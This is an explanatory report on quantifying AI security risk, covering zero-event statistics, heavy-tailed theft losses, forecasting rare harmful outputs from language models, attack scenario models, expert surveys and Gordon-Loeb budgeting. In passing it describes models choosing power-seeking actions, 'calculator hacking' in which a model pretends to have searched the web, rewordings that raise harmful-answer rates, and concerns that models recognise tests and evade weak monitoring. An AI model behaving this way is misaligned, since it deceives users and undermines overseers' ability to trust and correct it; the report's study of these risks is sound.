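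They also show that a conservative estimate of a rate can lead to an incautious conclusion. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The program had never had a false positive, so its false-positive rate had to be estimated from zero events. Using the rule of three's conservative upper bound for that rate gave about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, while using the average from a prior based on expert advice gave about 5%. If a theft detector has never raised a false alarm and a security team assumes the highest false-alarm rate consistent with that record, the team will likewise be too quick to dismiss the first real alert.

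### Kinds of incident not yet seen

These methods need a named threat. For threat C, which nobody has listed, there is no count to update, but an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking can say something about how complete a list is. It uses the kinds of incident that have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is approximately:

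number of kinds seen once / total number of incidents

Suppose a company has a log of 200 incidents, and 12 kinds appear in it only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a kind missing from the log is 12/200, or 6%. The reasoning treats each of the 200 incidents as equally likely to have come last, and 12 of them would then have been of a kind not found among the other 199. About three of the next 50 incidents should be of kinds missing from the log.

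Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher, brought the estimate into software testing. A fuzzer is a program that runs another program on automatically generated inputs to make it fail. Böhme treats the inputs like animals caught by an ecologist and the program's different behaviors like species. If many behaviors have turned up only once, the fuzzer will probably find more, so further testing is worthwhile. If almost every behavior has turned up many times, the next input is unlikely to reveal a new one. It is therefore also unlikely to reveal a new bug, because triggering one would count as a new behavior.

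The method works better for a fuzzer than for an incident log, because a fuzzer can draw millions of inputs by a known procedure. Incidents reach a log through victims, who notice some kinds much more readily than others. The estimate also depends on how an analyst sorts the incidents into kinds. If the analyst files all 12 one-off incidents under "other", no kind appears only once and the estimate drops from 6% to zero.

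Some kinds of failure are missing from every classification until someone recognizes them as failures. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of an Android tool for cropping images. Google introduced it in 2018, but researchers didn't find until 2023 that the cropped part of a picture, which might show a credit card number, remained in the file. For five years, a count of the tool's known kinds of failure would have omitted one that was happening all the time.

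The Good-Turing estimate does not measure severity. A 6% chance that the next incident will be of a new kind covers both a new prank and a new way to steal a model's weights. A company can use the estimate to judge how often to expect new kinds of incident, but it cannot multiply the estimate by a loss to get a budget for threat C.

### Heavy tails and the Binance theft

Even an accurate incident rate leads to a poor budget if the estimated loss per incident is wrong. The invented company assumed that each stolen credential costs $100,000. Suppose instead that 99% of these thefts cost $100,000 and 1% cost $100 million, because the thief reaches something valuable. The true average is then about $1.1 million, but the average from any single year with 50 thefts will be well below or well above that. There is a 61% chance that none of the 50 is a large theft, and the company would then calculate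 an average of $100,000, about one-eleventh of the true figure. If one is large, the average for the year is about $2.1 million, nearly twice the true figure.

A distribution has a heavy tail when a few very large events make up most of the total. In an extreme case, raising a loss threshold tenfold makes losses above it ten times rarer. Each tenfold range of losses then adds the same amount to the average, so losses between $1 million and $10 million add as much as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion. The average keeps growing as larger losses are included, up to the largest possible loss, which may be far beyond anything on record.

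Cryptocurrency thefts show the pattern. Hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). By early October 2025, the analytics firm Elliptic had linked just over $2 billion in thefts that year to North Korea. One attack on the exchange Bybit accounted for $1.5 billion of this, and more than thirty other hacks made up the rest.

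If the total was $2 billion and there were 30 hacks besides Bybit, those 30 averaged about $17 million. Adding Bybit raises the average to about $65 million, and adding Binance raises it to about $260 million. This is only an illustration because it omits thefts between October 2025 and the attack on Binance, but it shows how two events can increase an average fifteenfold while the typical theft stays about the same. Anyone who had planned for a year like 2025, which included a record theft, would have prepared for less than a third of what Binance lost in a day.

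IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that Binance drew on an emergency fund, another insurance fund and its corporate treasury. The exchange intended to restore the emergency fund to about $1 billion, which is less than a sixth of the $6.3 billion stolen. The final loss may be smaller, because partners helped freeze close to $3 billion within the first day. The tail of a loss database therefore depends on whether it records the amounts stolen or the amounts victims failed to recover.

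How far the theft counts as an AI incident is disputed. According to Futurism, Binance's investigators described the hijacking of one of the company's AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI. Whether a database counts the theft could change the average loss from AI incidents by more than all the smaller incidents combined.

### Forecasting rare model behavior from small tests

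AI developers face the zero-event problem whenever they test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for a way to learn more from tests that found nothing.

This approach relies on the randomness of a language model's answers. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of producing the behavior. A developer can measure or calculate that probability even if the behavior never appears during testing, instead of counting each failed attack as a zero.

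Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

A developer fits the constants C and c to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extends the curve to larger numbers of prompts. In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^(−6) and the riskiest in 1,000 a probability of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and on the fitted curve it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

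To test this, they generated 100,000 prompts designed to get instructions from a model for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, this was the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate. They also wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions and forecast how many would lead a model to choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the test prompts instead of the riskiest ten. The table gives their average errors as factors.

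| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the new prompts | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 test prompts) | 20-fold | 300-fold |
| Share of instructions that lead to misaligned actions | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

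The extreme-value method was much better than the log-normal curve, and its errors were less dangerous because it underestimated the highest probability only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the curve. Its typical error was still large, at 50-fold. The method came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

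Rough forecasts can still help to divide a budget. Jones and colleagues had a fixed amount of computing power and used their forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, one of which took more computing power to run. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. They were right 79% of the time when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, which is when the choice mattered most.

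The study extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test prompts to a billion would cover six, and nobody has checked whether the curve continues that far.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a model gives any harmful answer, rather than the probability of one particular harmful text. They altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version and corrected for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, for example, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. A single try reveals little about this risk. One open model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once,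 but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

Angell and colleagues then used extreme-value theory to predict the worst case among requests they had held back, with good results. The test was fairly easy, though, because many of the held-back requests were rewordings of ones already in the sample. The researchers had reworded 309 requests 25 times each and split the versions at random.

Their method requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders usually lack. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only prompts and answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, such as an answer being long, then a long answer being very long, and so on. If each of four steps has a probability of 10%, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and no step requires a huge sample.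 With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models give extremely long answers, which can drive up costs in the way OWASP's entry for unbounded consumption describes. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they caution against reading the results as rates in actual use.

Williams and colleagues tested models under conditions closer to actual use. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and compared the rates with those observed after release. Over 60 comparisons across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate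 was 35.2, 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of simulation will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations if it covers only 1 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. If none of the million conversations contains a catastrophe, then by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 3 per million, which is 30 times the true rate in this example.

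None of these probabilities is an incident rate, which also depends on how many people ask and what they do with the answers.

### When the future does not resemble the past

These estimates all assume that future events come from the same source as past ones. The rule of three assumes that the rate of events stays constant, Good-Turing assumes that the mix of event types stays constant, and extreme-value forecasts assume that prompts keep coming from the same source.

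The company's bound for threat B doesn't hold if the rate is rising steadily. Suppose the rate doubles every year. Most of the company's years without a theft were then years when thefts were unlikely anyway. If the rate in the fifth year was λ, the expected number of thefts over all five years was λ × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16), or about 1.94λ. Setting this equal to 3 gives an upper bound of 1.5 expected thefts for the fifth year and 3.1 for the sixth. The upper bound on next year's expected loss is therefore $1.5 billion, compared with $300 million if the rate were constant.

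New models can change a rate more abruptly. In the ChatGPT data of Williams and colleagues, extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 cases per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and rose again to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The earliest figure rests on very few cases, so chance may explain part of the first jump. Self-harm content, by contrast, stayed between 3.7 and 5.6 throughout. Past rates often predicted new ones well, and assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the simulation. But that assumption works best when rates barely change, which is when a developer has little need of a forecast. Among the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate for eight.

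Adaptive attackers, who choose their targets after seeing the defenses, cause a different problem because they do not sample at random. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers keep drawing prompts from the same source whatever the model does. Angell and colleagues found that, for one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million, but the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 28%. An average over prompts therefore greatly understates the risk from an attacker who tries all 25 and keeps the best one.

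Attackers also copy one another, so incidents arrive in clusters. If one new technique works against ten companies, ten thefts may follow within a month of its discovery. Before the discovery, five years without a theft at each company would have looked like 50 company-years of independent evidence, even though all ten records depended on the technique remaining unknown.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) concludes that developers should keep updating their risk models with new incidents, evaluations and the results of simulated attacks. For a rate, that can mean discarding old data. The invented company could count only the time since it last released a much stronger model or attackers acquired one. If that was six months ago, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/0.5, or 6 thefts a year. This bound is more defensible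 than the earlier figure of 0.6, but it is of little use for setting a budget, and a company that releases much stronger models twice a year will never get a much lower bound from its own clean record.

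## Filling the gaps with scenarios and expert judgment

The invented company can learn more about threat B by dividing the theft of its model weights into steps. A thief has to enter the network, reach the servers that hold the weights, and copy a very large file before anyone stops the transfer. The company may have evidence about each step from penetration tests or from attacks that failed partway, even if nobody has completed all three. A scenario model combines that evidence into a rate for the whole theft.

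### Splitting an attack into steps

The model multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success at each step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. The risk that AI adds is the difference between the results for attackers with and without AI. The table shows this calculation for threat B.

| All figures invented | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 4 | 6 |
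| Thief enters the network | 20% | 30% |
| Thief reaches the weights | 10% | 20% |
| Thief copies them out | 25% | 25% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Thefts per year | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Expected loss per year, at $500 million each | $10 million | $45 million |

AI multiplies the expected loss by 4.5 here, although none of the inputs more than doubles. The measure that halves the rate costs $8 million a year. It would reduce the expected loss by $5 million without AI and by $22.5 million with it, so whether it is worth its cost depends on the estimates in the right-hand column, for which the company has the least evidence.

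Single figures also don't show how uncertain the company is. Suppose that, without AI, the chance of entering the network is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the chance of reaching the weights 5% or 15%, and the chance of copying them out 10% or 40%. The averages are the same as in the table, but there are now eight combinations. The expected loss ranges from $1 million a year if all three chances are low to $36 million if all are high, and the measure would pay for itself in only one of the eight. A Monte Carlo simulation does the same with continuous ranges. It draws a random value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

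The average over the eight combinations is still $10 million only because the three uncertainties are independent. If they all depend on how good the company's security team is, the chances will be either all low or all high. That leaves only the two extreme combinations, and the average rises to $18.5 million. Treating related steps as independent can therefore understate the risk by almost half, even if every individual estimate is correct.

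### Nine models of attacks with AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents scenario models for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The steps of each attack are based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics.

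Their most detailed example concerns gangs of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized firms through flaws in internet-facing software, steal data, encrypt the firm's files and demand a ransom. The baseline, for gangs that get no real help from AI, is:

10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The gangs have at least an even chance of succeeding at each of the nine steps, but multiplying those probabilities gives an attempt only a 6.4% chance of success.

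The evidence for some of these inputs is thin. Murray and colleagues estimated the number of gangs by assuming that about 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from the main suppliers. They multiplied this by a series of shares, some from industry surveys and some assumed, and got about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They had three estimates of attempts per gang, which were 150 from the hours of work an attack takes, 350 from victim counts and court cases, and 400 from how often a gang would need a success to stay motivated. They chose 200. As a check, they extended the gangs' implied income to all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to one published estimate of $813 million for 2024. But the check covers only ransoms, and about four-fifths of the damage in the model is the victims' cost of recovery.

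The harder part is estimating how AI changes these figures, because no data connect an AI model's test scores with its usefulness to a criminal. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. They told each expert the hardest task an AI could complete, then asked for estimates of the number of gangs, the chance of entry and the other factors if attackers had that AI. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of five tasks under each of ten factors, and give a range and a reason for each estimate. Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. They made their estimates, discussed them and then made them again.

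Some of the links between benchmarks and crimes are weak. For instance, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. Murray and colleagues tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench but noted that the two may have little to do with each other.

The nine experts worked only on the model of ransomware attacks against smaller firms. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare them with the human experts. The AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the AI estimates was sometimes less than a tenth of what the human experts expected. If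 the same bias applies to the other eight models, their risk estimates are too low.

AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The AI estimators attributed this to the tools of the time, which they said would hinder these skilled attackers more than help them. But the estimators had also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which removes the largest values and lowers the average. At least part of the fall is therefore an artifact of how they expressed their uncertainty.

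For ransomware against smaller firms, the AI estimators' answers led to these yearly totals:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that can do every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high figure is about 200 times the low one. The human experts were even less certain, especially about more capable AI. The $103 million is not comparable to the baseline of $102 million, because the baseline simply multiplies best guesses together, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution with a long tail. The small difference between them therefore doesn't show that the AI of 2025 had no effect.

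Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but think the models can help set priorities. AI seemed to help attackers most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though this varied from model to model. A defender could use that to decide which step to make harder. The models leave out any response by defenders, and they assume that safeguards don't stop attackers from using an AI's full abilities.

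They also work only for attacks that already happen. If amateurs have never sabotaged a uranium plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI gives zero. Someone then has to pick an absolute number with nothing to base it on. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't model an attack nobody has thought of.

### Pricing imagined catastrophes

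*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts with the list of threats itself, dividing possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined and those that "God alone knows". An event can move from unimagined to imagined to observed, but never back, if someone keeps good records. Experience eventually reveals everything that can happen, but it may take a very long time and the lessons may be terrible. Dark speculation aims to move events into the imagined category sooner.

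This approach is modeled on US terrorism insurance. In one official exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the time of day. No such attack had happened, but an insurer could look up which of its clients had buildings or workers under the plume.

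Carpenter and colleagues would make this a routine for AI. An agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or part of a government, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates the probability of the event over a given period and the loss if it happens. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have occurred. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and writes another.

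As with threat B, the expected loss per year is the rate times the average loss. Suppose the invented company's writers describe an attacker who corrupts the AI tool that writes most of the company's code, and the underwriters estimate a 1% chance of this per year and a loss of $300 million if it happens. The threat, which was part of C before the exercise, is now a known unknown with an expected loss of $3 million a year.

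A good scenario also includes a point at which a different action, by a person or a machine, would have prevented the catastrophe. Defenders can use that point to see where money might help, which they can't learn from a probability alone. People who didn't write the scenario should estimate its probability, because writers who have just spent a week making a disaster plausible are badly placed to judge how likely it is.

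Adding detail to a scenario makes the loss easier to estimate but can only lower the scenario's probability, though people easily mistake a vivid story for a likely one. The chance of a bomb on that corner of Atlanta at 11:00 on that Tuesday was practically zero. The useful figure is the chance of any broadly similar attack, and somebody has to decide which attacks count as similar. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise didn't have to decide this because they were asked only about losses, but underwriters who must also supply a probability do.

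The method can't estimate the risk from events nobody has imagined. If the estimates for imagined events are sound, adding them to those for observed events gives a minimum for the total risk. A team could also track how often new rounds of scenario writing produce new kinds of catastrophe, much as Böhme does with software tests. But if the scenarios start to repeat, that may only mean the writers have run out of ideas, and attackers may still find others.

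Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to calm some fears. Someone who worries about a vague catastrophe may give it a high probability, then lower that probability after trying to write down each step that would lead to it.

### What 272 experts expected

Researchers can also ask experts for probabilities directly, without detailed scenarios. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran in September, October and November 2025.

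The study covered 24 kinds of risk from AI, including discrimination and job losses as well as attacks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

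If companies and governments took no further precautions against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 ("more than 10%" in the abstract). They gave 21% to the category of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 21.5% to AI with dangerous capabilities. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, both estimates fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

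These numbers depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". But the study would also count a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody as a catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, and Saeri and colleagues mention this higher threshold as a reason not to compare the two sets of estimates directly. Their own scale also has a gap, since the level below catastrophe ends at $10 billion and a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

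The 18 probabilities also can't be combined as if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this because the same events could cause several of the catastrophes together, and because they never asked for a combined figure. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

Averages also hide disagreement. An average of 21% could come from a panel that all said 21%, or from one in which four-fifths said 5% and the rest said 85%. The experts differed most over how much probability to give to catastrophe. The published interval for cyberattacks and weapons, 15% to 27.5%, mainly shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, and it doesn't measure how wrong such experts might be.

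The experts' estimates might be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practiced forecasters do. This bias would not change the ranking of risks if all the experts shared it equally, but each expert rated only familiar fields, so it could differ from one risk to another. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th in the severity ratings but eighth when all the experts chose their top concerns from the whole list.

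The categories are also too broad for a security budget. One category includes both a state's autonomous weapons program and a lone criminal with an AI tool. The study is more useful to a government choosing which areas of risk to examine first than to a company pricing a defense.

### The dispute over unvalidated probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of a more extreme risk, human extinction caused by AI, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. These estimates look like the ones insurers use, so people trust them similarly, but no validated method produced them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they are "a facade of quantification" over vague intuitions.

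A forecaster could try to persuade a skeptic by counting similar past events, as car insurers do. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, which is accurate enough for their purpose. Extinction by AI has no comparable past events. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal little about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster could also calculate the risk from a reliable theory. This works fairly well for asteroid impacts, which are purely physical events, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and stating it as a number doesn't give a skeptic a reason to accept it.

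Their objection is partly political. A government has to justify its restrictions to those they burden, such as companies that want to release open AI models, and it can't do that with a probability whose source nobody can explain.

Narayanan and Kapoor still see value in some forecasting. Narayanan advises a panel of experts who forecast the progress and effects of AI, and considers its work extremely valuable. They also accept that extinction forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. Their argument therefore allows for many estimates in AI security. The invented company spends its own money and doesn't owe the public a justification for its estimate of threat B. For ransomware, thousands of past cases can inform at least the part of the model without AI. The objection applies more strongly to the MIT-led study, because many of its risks have no past cases to count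 and its results are meant to guide governments.

One argument for publishing numerical estimates is that they are easier to correct than adjectives. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may disagree by a factor of 100 without noticing. If they each fill in a model like that of Murray and colleagues, they may find that they agree on the number of gangs but not on the chance of a gang getting in, and can then look for evidence on that chance. Saeri and colleagues defend their figures more modestly, as a summary of expert beliefs rather than a measure of real frequencies.

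Another reply is that a decision-maker can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number. If the company turns down the $8 million measure, it is acting as if thefts of weights were rare. That is a good reason to make an estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. The argument also applies less well to governments, which can defend some policies without a probability, for example because the policies are cheap or help against several threats.

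Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a position between the two sides. It is skeptical of precise-looking probabilities of catastrophe, but recommends examining the paths by which one could happen and the assumptions behind the mathematics. It also argues that new risks are likely to resemble old ones more than either side admits. A scenario model can be examined in this way much more fully than an average of experts' overall impressions.

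### The chance that the model is wrong

Very low estimates have a problem of their own. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described it in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth as their main case. Physicists had argued that the probability was tiny. But that figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and arguments can fail through a wrong theory, an unsuitable model or a slip in the calculation. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

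P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an analyst tells the invented company that the chance of a theft of its weights is one in a million per year. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of a theft is one in a hundred. The first term is then about one in a million and the second is 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. The company should use their sum, about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the analyst's estimate. Lowering the analyst's estimate to one in a billion would change almost nothing, since the second term would stay the same. To get a lower figure, the company would have to make a mistake less likely, for example by asking a second team to analyze the problem with a different method.

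The same doubts change larger estimates much less. An estimate of 5%, for example, would become 4.96%. The formula therefore matters most when someone uses a very low number as a reason to spend nothing. It still needs a value for P(X | not A), the risk if the analysis is wrong, which has to come from a prior. Someone who chooses a large value can make almost any danger look worth preventing.

### Agreeing that risk is low while doubting the method

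AI developers now publish long arguments that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, covers dangers including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other forms of misalignment. The limitations the company lists include that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

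METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher.

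These judgments are compatible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and a method gives a result of "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low but also in 80% of cases where it is high. A "low" result then reduces the chance that the risk is high only from 10% to about 8.6%. If the method missed only 5% of high-risk cases, the same result would reduce it to about 0.6%. A reviewer who thinks the method is closer to the first case will learn little from the result and will need other grounds for thinking the risk is low.

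For Jurkovic and colleagues, those grounds were the models' limited abilities. In the formula, P(not A) may be large because the argument about alignment could well be wrong, but P(X | not A) is small as long as even a misaligned model can do only limited damage. That protection weakens as models become more capable, even if the argument stays the same.

The review had limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions stayed the same. Examples found only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than readers of the public version would suppose.

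METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about a different danger, that AI could automate AI research and speed it up. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on this danger in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic provided a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time for the models that existed on July 15, but it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

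## Letting observed attacks direct the budget

When a company already knows a threat's rate and cost, it can decide what to spend on defense by working out how much loss each extra dollar would prevent. It does not need scenarios or expert panels. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting scholars, built a model of this decision in 2002, and it has become a common benchmark for spending on known risks.

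### The 37% limit

In the Gordon-Loeb model, L is the loss from a breach, v is the probability of a breach with current defenses, and z is the extra money spent on security. The function S(z, v) gives the probability of a breach after that spending. The expected net benefit is:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. The model assumes that each dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and that no amount of spending reduces that probability to zero. For two broad classes of S, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is never more than vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss before the extra spending. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, mathematicians have since extended the result to many other functions.

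A simple case shows where the number comes from. Suppose each $1 million removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains, so that S(z, v) = v × e^(−kz), where a larger k means a more effective defense. The best amount to spend is then ln(kvL)/k. As a fraction of vL, this is ln(x)/x, with x = kvL, and it peaks at 1/e when x equals e. For the invented company's threat A, stolen credentials, the expected loss is $5 million a year:

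| Share of remaining thefts that each $1 million prevents (invented) | Best yearly spending | Spending as a share of expected loss | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Nothing | 0% | $5 million |
| 42% | $1.8 million | 37% | $1.8 million |
| 63% | $1.6 million | 32% | $1 million |
| 86% | $1.2 million | 23% | $0.5 million |

A weak defense is not worth buying, and a very strong one provides most of its protection for little money. Threat A therefore justifies spending at most about $1.8 million of the company's $20 million budget. For threat B, the theft of model weights, the limit is $1.8 million if thefts happen once in a hundred years and $18 million if they happen once in ten. The company can't use the model to set a budget for threat B until it knows how often thefts happen.

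The most exposed system does not always deserve the most money. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives an example of two databases, each worth $100 million. The one with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million, but the one with an 80% chance gets only $3 million. The example assumes that spending reduces risk fastest where defenses are weakest, so after $3 million the remaining risk is too small to justify a fourth million.

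Some defenses justify spending more than the 37% limit. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs a function that satisfies all the original assumptions but calls for spending almost 50% of the expected loss. Without the requirement that the function's second derivative be continuous, the figure rises to almost 100%. The extreme case is a defense that reduces the threat in proportion to spending until the threat is gone. If $4.9 million would eliminate threat A and half that amount would halve it, every dollar prevents slightly more than a dollar of loss, and the company should spend the full $4.9 million. A security bill above 37% of the expected loss should be checked, but it may still be worth paying.

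### When attackers choose their targets

The Gordon-Loeb model does not include attackers who react to defenses. If a thief finds one system well protected and attacks another instead, the money spent on the first system has moved the loss rather than prevented it.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) finds that a defender facing chance events should concentrate money on the sites where it prevents the most damage, while a defender facing an opponent should spread money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally.

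Suppose the invented company has $3 million to divide between a customer database and a code repository. One attack a year gets through, and without new defenses it would cost $10 million at either place. Each $1 million of defense reduces that loss by $1 million at the database and by $2 million at the repository.

| Plan (all figures invented) | Loss if the database is hit | Loss if the repository is hit | Average loss if each is equally likely | Loss if the attacker picks the worse one |
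|---|---|---|---|---|
| All $3 million on the repository | $10 million | $4 million | $7 million | $10 million |
| $2 million on the database, $1 million on the repository | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| $1.5 million on each | $8.5 million | $7 million | $7.75 million | $8.5 million |

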